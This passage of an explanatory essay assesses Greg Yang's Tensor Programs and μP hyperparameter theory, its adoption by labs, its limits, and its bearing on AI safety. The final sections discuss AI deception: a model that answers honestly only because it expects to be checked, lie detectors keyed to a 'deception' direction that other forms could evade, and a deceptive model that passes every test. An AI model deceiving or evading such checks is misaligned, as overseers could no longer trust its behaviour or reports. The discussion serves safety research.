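However, Bordelon, Noci and colleagues used the same 1/√L factor in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* and reported that hyperparameters transferred across width and depth in image models, including vision transformers.

In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues proposed a different rule for transformers, CompleteP. It multiplies each block's output by 1/L and doesn't shrink the learning rate with depth. The joint effect is then about 1/L per block and adds up to about 1, so it doesn't vanish as depth grows. But the random starting contributions add up to only about 1/√L, and diversity fades. The tests in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) favor CompleteP's approach. With Muon, an optimizer that treats each table of weights as a whole, the best learning rate stayed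 about the same across depths under CompleteP-style scaling but not under Depth-μP-style scaling.

These results support a weaker version of the thesis. Thinking about infinite depth helped researchers find a rule that works, but they first had to decide what the limit should preserve. Yang and colleagues chose diversity and got a rule that suits one-layer blocks. CompleteP's scaling falls in a region that Yang's group had classified as "redundant" for such blocks. If researchers can recognize the right limit only after testing which settings transfer, the thesis is more useful as a research strategy than as a prediction.

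*μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also applies the approach to enlarging a trained model, a task that Yang's papers did not cover. The method replaces each unit with several identical copies and divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies, so the wider network gives exactly the same outputs. The paper proves that, with suitably rescaled learning rates, the copies stay identical throughout training. This would waste the extra capacity, so the method adds a little random noise to the weights. An extension of Tensor Programs determines how the noise must scale with width so that it neither vanishes nor drowns out what the small model learned. Engineers can then tune the process on small models and copy the settings to large ones. The method applies only to increases in width.

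### Which laboratories use it?

Kosson and colleagues list several models whose published recipes use variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The largest model in a listed family may not have used μP, however. Lingle notes that Cerebras applied it only up to 2.7 billion parameters, although its largest model had 13 billion.

The evidence is thinner for the best-known commercial models. For Llama 4, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP, which Kosson and colleagues think is probably similar to μP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, but that doesn't show that OpenAI used the method. xAI probably did use μP for Grok, since Lingle counts Grok-1 among the models that adopted it, and Kosson and colleagues say that Grok-2's configuration files suggest its use. But the only evidence that μP was a "critical component" is Yang's own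 statement.

Laboratories can also scale up their training settings without deriving them from an infinite limit. DeepSeek, for example, trained models at various scales and fitted formulas that predict the best learning rate and batch size from the computing budget. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that such formulas can require compute-intensive searches and may fail outside the range of the data used to fit them.

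### How much of scaling does it cover?

μTransfer gives engineers a cheaper way to find good settings for a model whose size they have already chosen. It doesn't tell them how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. *Tensor Programs V* explicitly leaves aside the search for the best scale. μP's derivation also assumes a fixed dataset, while laboratories usually increase the amount of data along with the model.

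Yang and his co-authors found that settings transferred fairly well across batch size, text length and training time, as long as the small runs were not too small. This is an empirical result that the infinite-width theory doesn't explain. Dropout and weight decay, which help prevent a model from memorizing its training data, did not transfer well, because the right amount depends on how much data there is. The team chose settings by hand for the final stage of the BERT experiment, in which they adapted the model to particular tasks. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a blog post about the work, lists this kind of fine-tuning among areas where nobody had yet applied the method.

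The experiments on language models described here cover pretraining but not reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Yang's stated goal is a theory of the optimal way to scale networks, which would have to cover both. So far the theory has produced well-tested rules for width and disputed ones for depth.

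## What has he said about AGI and safety, and what bears on it?

Yang said at xAI's public discussion on 14 July 2023 that he took up mathematics because he wanted to build AGI. Ten years earlier, as a student at Harvard, he had grown tired of following the same path as everyone else, so he took time off and became a DJ and dubstep producer. During the break he also thought about free will, quantum physics and what computers can and can't do. By the end of it he had decided that "first and foremost" he wanted to make AGI happen. He hoped to create something smarter than himself and, by building on it, to see far more of reality than he could alone.

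He started on the textbooks only then, because he had come to see mathematics as the language underlying all of science. His faith in mathematics therefore can't have begun with the success of Tensor Programs, which came later.

By 2023 he thought people were approaching AGI, and he compared the science of neural networks to physics in the early 1900s. He also said he was excited about creating an AI "as good as myself or even better" at new mathematics and new science. That autumn, LongPort's *Musk xAI's first research findings are released!* (2023) reported that he described his research at xAI as "Math for AI" and "AI for Math". The first covers his theory of networks, and the second his hope of creating such an AI.

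Yang doesn't appear to have publicly given a date for AGI, or a view on catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development. In the same session, Elon Musk guessed that AGI would arrive around 2029, called for regulation, argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be the safest kind, and said that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental problem. Yang spoke at the same event and worked for the same company, but he may not share these opinions.

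### AI as a mathematician

Musk's example of a fundamental problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said of a solution, "I don't see it". In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it passed.

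This bears out Yang's hope very well. No human had solved the problem in 167 years, so an AI that helps to solve it is at least as good at proving theorems as the mathematicians Yang had in mind. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes other results from the same ten days. For example, a 16-year-old settled combinatorial conjectures by running her own AI system from a laptop. This fits the promise in Yang's launch post that AI would open up mathematics to everyone.

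The post also promised understanding, but the evidence for that is more mixed. A 17-million-line proof can establish that a statement is true without showing a human reader why. VentureBeat adds that people still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the machines' output.

None of this shows that anyone needed a theory of wide networks. Even if Anthropic used μP or something like it to train Claude, laboratories can choose training settings in other ways, so the theory would deserve credit only for what Claude could not have done without it.

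Christian Szegedy, another of xAI's founders, had the same hope but took a different approach. In 2019 he proposed autoformalization, in which an AI translates human mathematics into proofs that a machine can check line by line. He aimed for a superhuman AI mathematician by 2029, then brought the target forward by three years, and in February 2024 he discussed a bet that one would exist by June 2026, according to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. His timing was about right, since OpenAI overturned the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and the Riemann proof followed in November.

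The argument for Szegedy's route is that a computer can check millions of attempted proofs without a human to mark them, which gives an AI a reliable signal to learn from. This argument does not depend on any research into the infinite-width limit.

### Where better algorithms come from

Evidence that AI has improved through better algorithms, and not only through more computers, favors Yang's view that theory is central. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR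 who likewise sees gains in computing efficiency as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Algorithmic progress means getting more from the same amount of computation. Suppose a laboratory doubles its computing power and also finds a training method that needs only a fifth as much computation for the same result. With the old method, it would have needed 2 × 5 = 10 times its original computing power to produce an equally good model. The factor of 5 measures how much the new method helps, and it would be the same whether someone derived the method from a theorem, guessed it, or found it after trying 200 alternatives.

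Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which require a lot of computing power. In that case, algorithmic progress would depend as much on computers as on mathematics.

The history of training methods supports this reading. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. This is stronger evidence because it comes from optimistic theorists. They also say it remains "fundamentally unclear" why the optimizers Adam and Muon consistently beat plain SGD at training language models. Theoretical ideas helped inspire some newer optimizers, but that is much less than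 proving the methods would work.

In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the paper, Jamie Simon described how large laboratories combine theory and experiment. Whole teams measure how each hyperparameter should change with every other one. They might plot two settings against each other and find that one grows roughly as the square of the other. They can use that rule at once, and a theorist can often explain the exponent later. Simon is willing to call such rules an early form of theory. On that broad definition, theory is already central to training large models, but Yang's claim was about mathematics, and in Simon's example the mathematical explanation comes after the useful rule.

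μP is the best counterexample, because theorists derived the rule first. Simon said that laboratories used it a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it is now "baked into" how people think about scaling. His account suggests wider adoption than published recipes can confirm, although he was not describing his own work at those laboratories.

There is also a limit to how much any theory of pretraining could explain. A model's perplexity measures how well it predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models (whose weights anyone can download) with the same perplexity. Newer models still scored higher on an index of capabilities. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight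 models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

By this estimate, roughly half of the improvement came from outside pretraining, mainly from later stages of training. Reinforcement learning is a large part of those stages, and Yang's published tests of hyperparameter transfer don't cover it. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to closed models such as Claude, and someone may yet extend the theory. But so far, Yang's best result improves only one part of pretraining.

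### Physics or mathematics?

Simon and colleagues share Yang's belief that a beautiful theory will turn out to describe neural networks. Their group of fourteen includes Arthur Jacot, who led the original work on the NTK limit. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. Just as mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would describe how training moves a network through the space of its possible weights.

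They see signs of the theory in simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, in infinite limits, in simple empirical laws, in rules for hyperparameters, and in patterns that recur across very different models. Yang's work supplies major examples of the limits and the hyperparameter rules. They illustrate why an infinite limit can be informative with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists derive it by letting the number of particles go to infinity, yet it accurately describes the finite gas in a real container.

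The group differs from Yang on method. It expects the field to develop more like a science than a branch of mathematics, and it prefers accurate predictions of typical behavior to rigorous guarantees about the worst case. Its approach is to measure something surprising in a real network, propose a simple law, and test that law on other networks. Proofs help, but the group can accept a law before anyone has proved it.

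μP itself shows why this might be the better approach. Simon and colleagues praise it and then note that its theory is asymptotic and "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness", since real networks are far narrower than the theory assumes. They list as an open question whether finite networks are properly understood as approximations to infinite ones. Yang's Optimal Scaling Thesis takes something close to this for granted.

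They also want a narrower theory than the phrase "theory of everything" suggests. They write that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world, so a useful theory has to leave out most details. But they want theirs to include the structure of natural data, which Tensor Programs takes as given. Two networks of the same design can become a translator and a weather forecaster because they train on different data. A theory that treats the data as an arbitrary input can't explain much of that difference.

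Their historical examples fit a modest version of Yang's claim. Inventors built working steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. Airplanes flew before aerodynamic theory matured, and the theory then led to better aircraft. By analogy, a theory of deep learning could become extremely valuable without having been necessary for the first AGI.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to the project, including that language models are far too complicated for a theory built from first principles. They reply that partial theories are already useful, as hyperparameter transfer shows, and that we can explain how to set a language model's learning rate without explaining the whole model. This is a persuasive defense of the theory's usefulness, but it doesn't support the claim that the theory is central.

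Another objection is that human theorists needn't bother, because AI will understand itself before people do. This has become harder to dismiss since the paper appeared in April 2026, because AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. The group thinks it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expects progress from scientists who work with AI. The Riemann proof came about that way. But the two halves of Yang's program are also in tension. If "AI for Math" succeeds first, AI may do most of the "Math for AI", and the theory would then be a product of very capable AI rather than the means of reaching it.

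### From predictable training to safe models

The third reply to that objection concerns safety. Unless people trust AI systems to police themselves, some humans will have to oversee them, and a theory that humans can follow would help. Yang states a similar aim on his homepage but gives no argument for it there, though others have supplied parts of one.

At the 2023 discussion, one of xAI's founders, whom the automatic transcript doesn't identify, said that aerospace engineers probably couldn't build a safe rocket without understanding how it works, and that xAI would take the same approach to AI. Daniel Kunin made a related point to Imbue about bridges. An engineer designs a bridge directly and can calculate when it will fall, whereas AI engineers choose the data, architecture and learning rate, and training turns these choices into a model that nobody designed in detail. A theory of training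 would connect the choices to the resulting model.

The most promising part of this argument is predicting the behavior of large models from small ones. Suppose a laboratory measures how often its models give a certain kind of dishonest answer, and the rate approaches a limit with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width. The rate is 9% at width 256 and 7% at width 1,024. Quadrupling the width halves the error, so the drop of 2 percentage points means the error fell from 4 points to 2, and the limit is 5%. At width 4,096 the error should halve again to 1 point, giving a rate of 6%. The laboratory would have this estimate before it trained the large model, and could change its plans if 6% was too high.

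Something similar already works for perplexity. Kaplan notes that researchers can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining from its pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set limits partly on this measure and agree not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Reliable forecasts would make such limits easier to respect, because a company would know in advance which training runs would break them. However, current forecasts come from curves fitted to earlier models, and Simon and colleagues say no existing theory can reliably predict the exponents of those curves from first principles in realistic settings.

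The dishonesty example also assumes that the two small models and the large one are trained on the same data for the same number of steps, and that dishonesty changes smoothly with width. But laboratories usually give a larger model more data and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage, in which models learn, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. So current theory describes pretraining best, but much of the training meant to make a model safe comes afterward.

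Even a perfect theory of width wouldn't show whether a network had learned to be honest or to lie. Suppose engineers train two identical networks, one on honest conversations and the other on conversations full of lies. μP prescribes the same starting weights for both and the same change in learning rate as they get wider. Its rules work equally well for either network, so they can't help anyone tell the two apart.

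The Master Theorem arguably covers the data too, since it determines the limiting output for any input after any fixed number of training steps, which in principle includes every lie the network would tell. But doing that calculation for a language model is far out of reach, and even a complete table of outputs wouldn't identify the model's goals. A model might answer honestly because it values honesty or because it expects someone to check. To tell which, researchers need to know in what situations the two motives would lead to different answers, or what is happening inside the network.

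The word "feature" also causes confusion because it has two meanings here. Yang's theorems are about how much a network's internal representations change, while safety researchers usually want to know what a feature represents, such as a person's name or an intention to deceive. A theorem can guarantee that the representations change without showing what they come to mean.

Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. In their analogy, the theory is physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside a trained network) is biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals is psychology. Simon told Imbue that quantum physics alone can hardly explain how people think, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics. Theory would therefore contribute to safety through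 interpretability, and the group describes two ways it could help.

One is to test the assumptions behind interpretability methods. Researchers often assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers. They may then build a lie detector that measures how far the network's state points in the "deception" direction. If deception sometimes takes another form, the detector will miss it. With a theory of when training produces such directions, researchers would know when to trust the detector. The group hopes to do the same for the assumptions that mechanisms occupy particular parts of a network, that each is active on only a few inputs, and that complex ones are built from simpler ones.

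The other is to explain how mechanisms form during training. Interpretability researchers have mostly examined finished models. If researchers knew what causes a harmful mechanism to form, engineers might be able to prevent it instead of searching for it afterwards. Timaeus, an AI safety organization, pursues this using singular learning theory, which connects the geometry of a network's error landscape to its internal structure. According to the podcast Manifold, which interviewed its director, Jesse Hoogland, the group aims to develop rigorous tools for evaluating, interpreting and aligning networks.

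This is a more direct route to safety than Yang's, but Dmitry Vaintrob argues that singular learning theory is rigorous only in a certain regime, and that the finite size and high dimensionality of real networks limit its practical use. He values the experiments it has inspired but doesn't think they confirm the theory. Theorists of the infinite-width limit face the same gap between idealized and real networks, but the gap matters more for safety. Engineers who use a slightly wrong theory to choose a learning rate can see the error in the training curve, whereas a slightly wrong theory of how deception develops could leave them with a deceptive model that passes every test they run.
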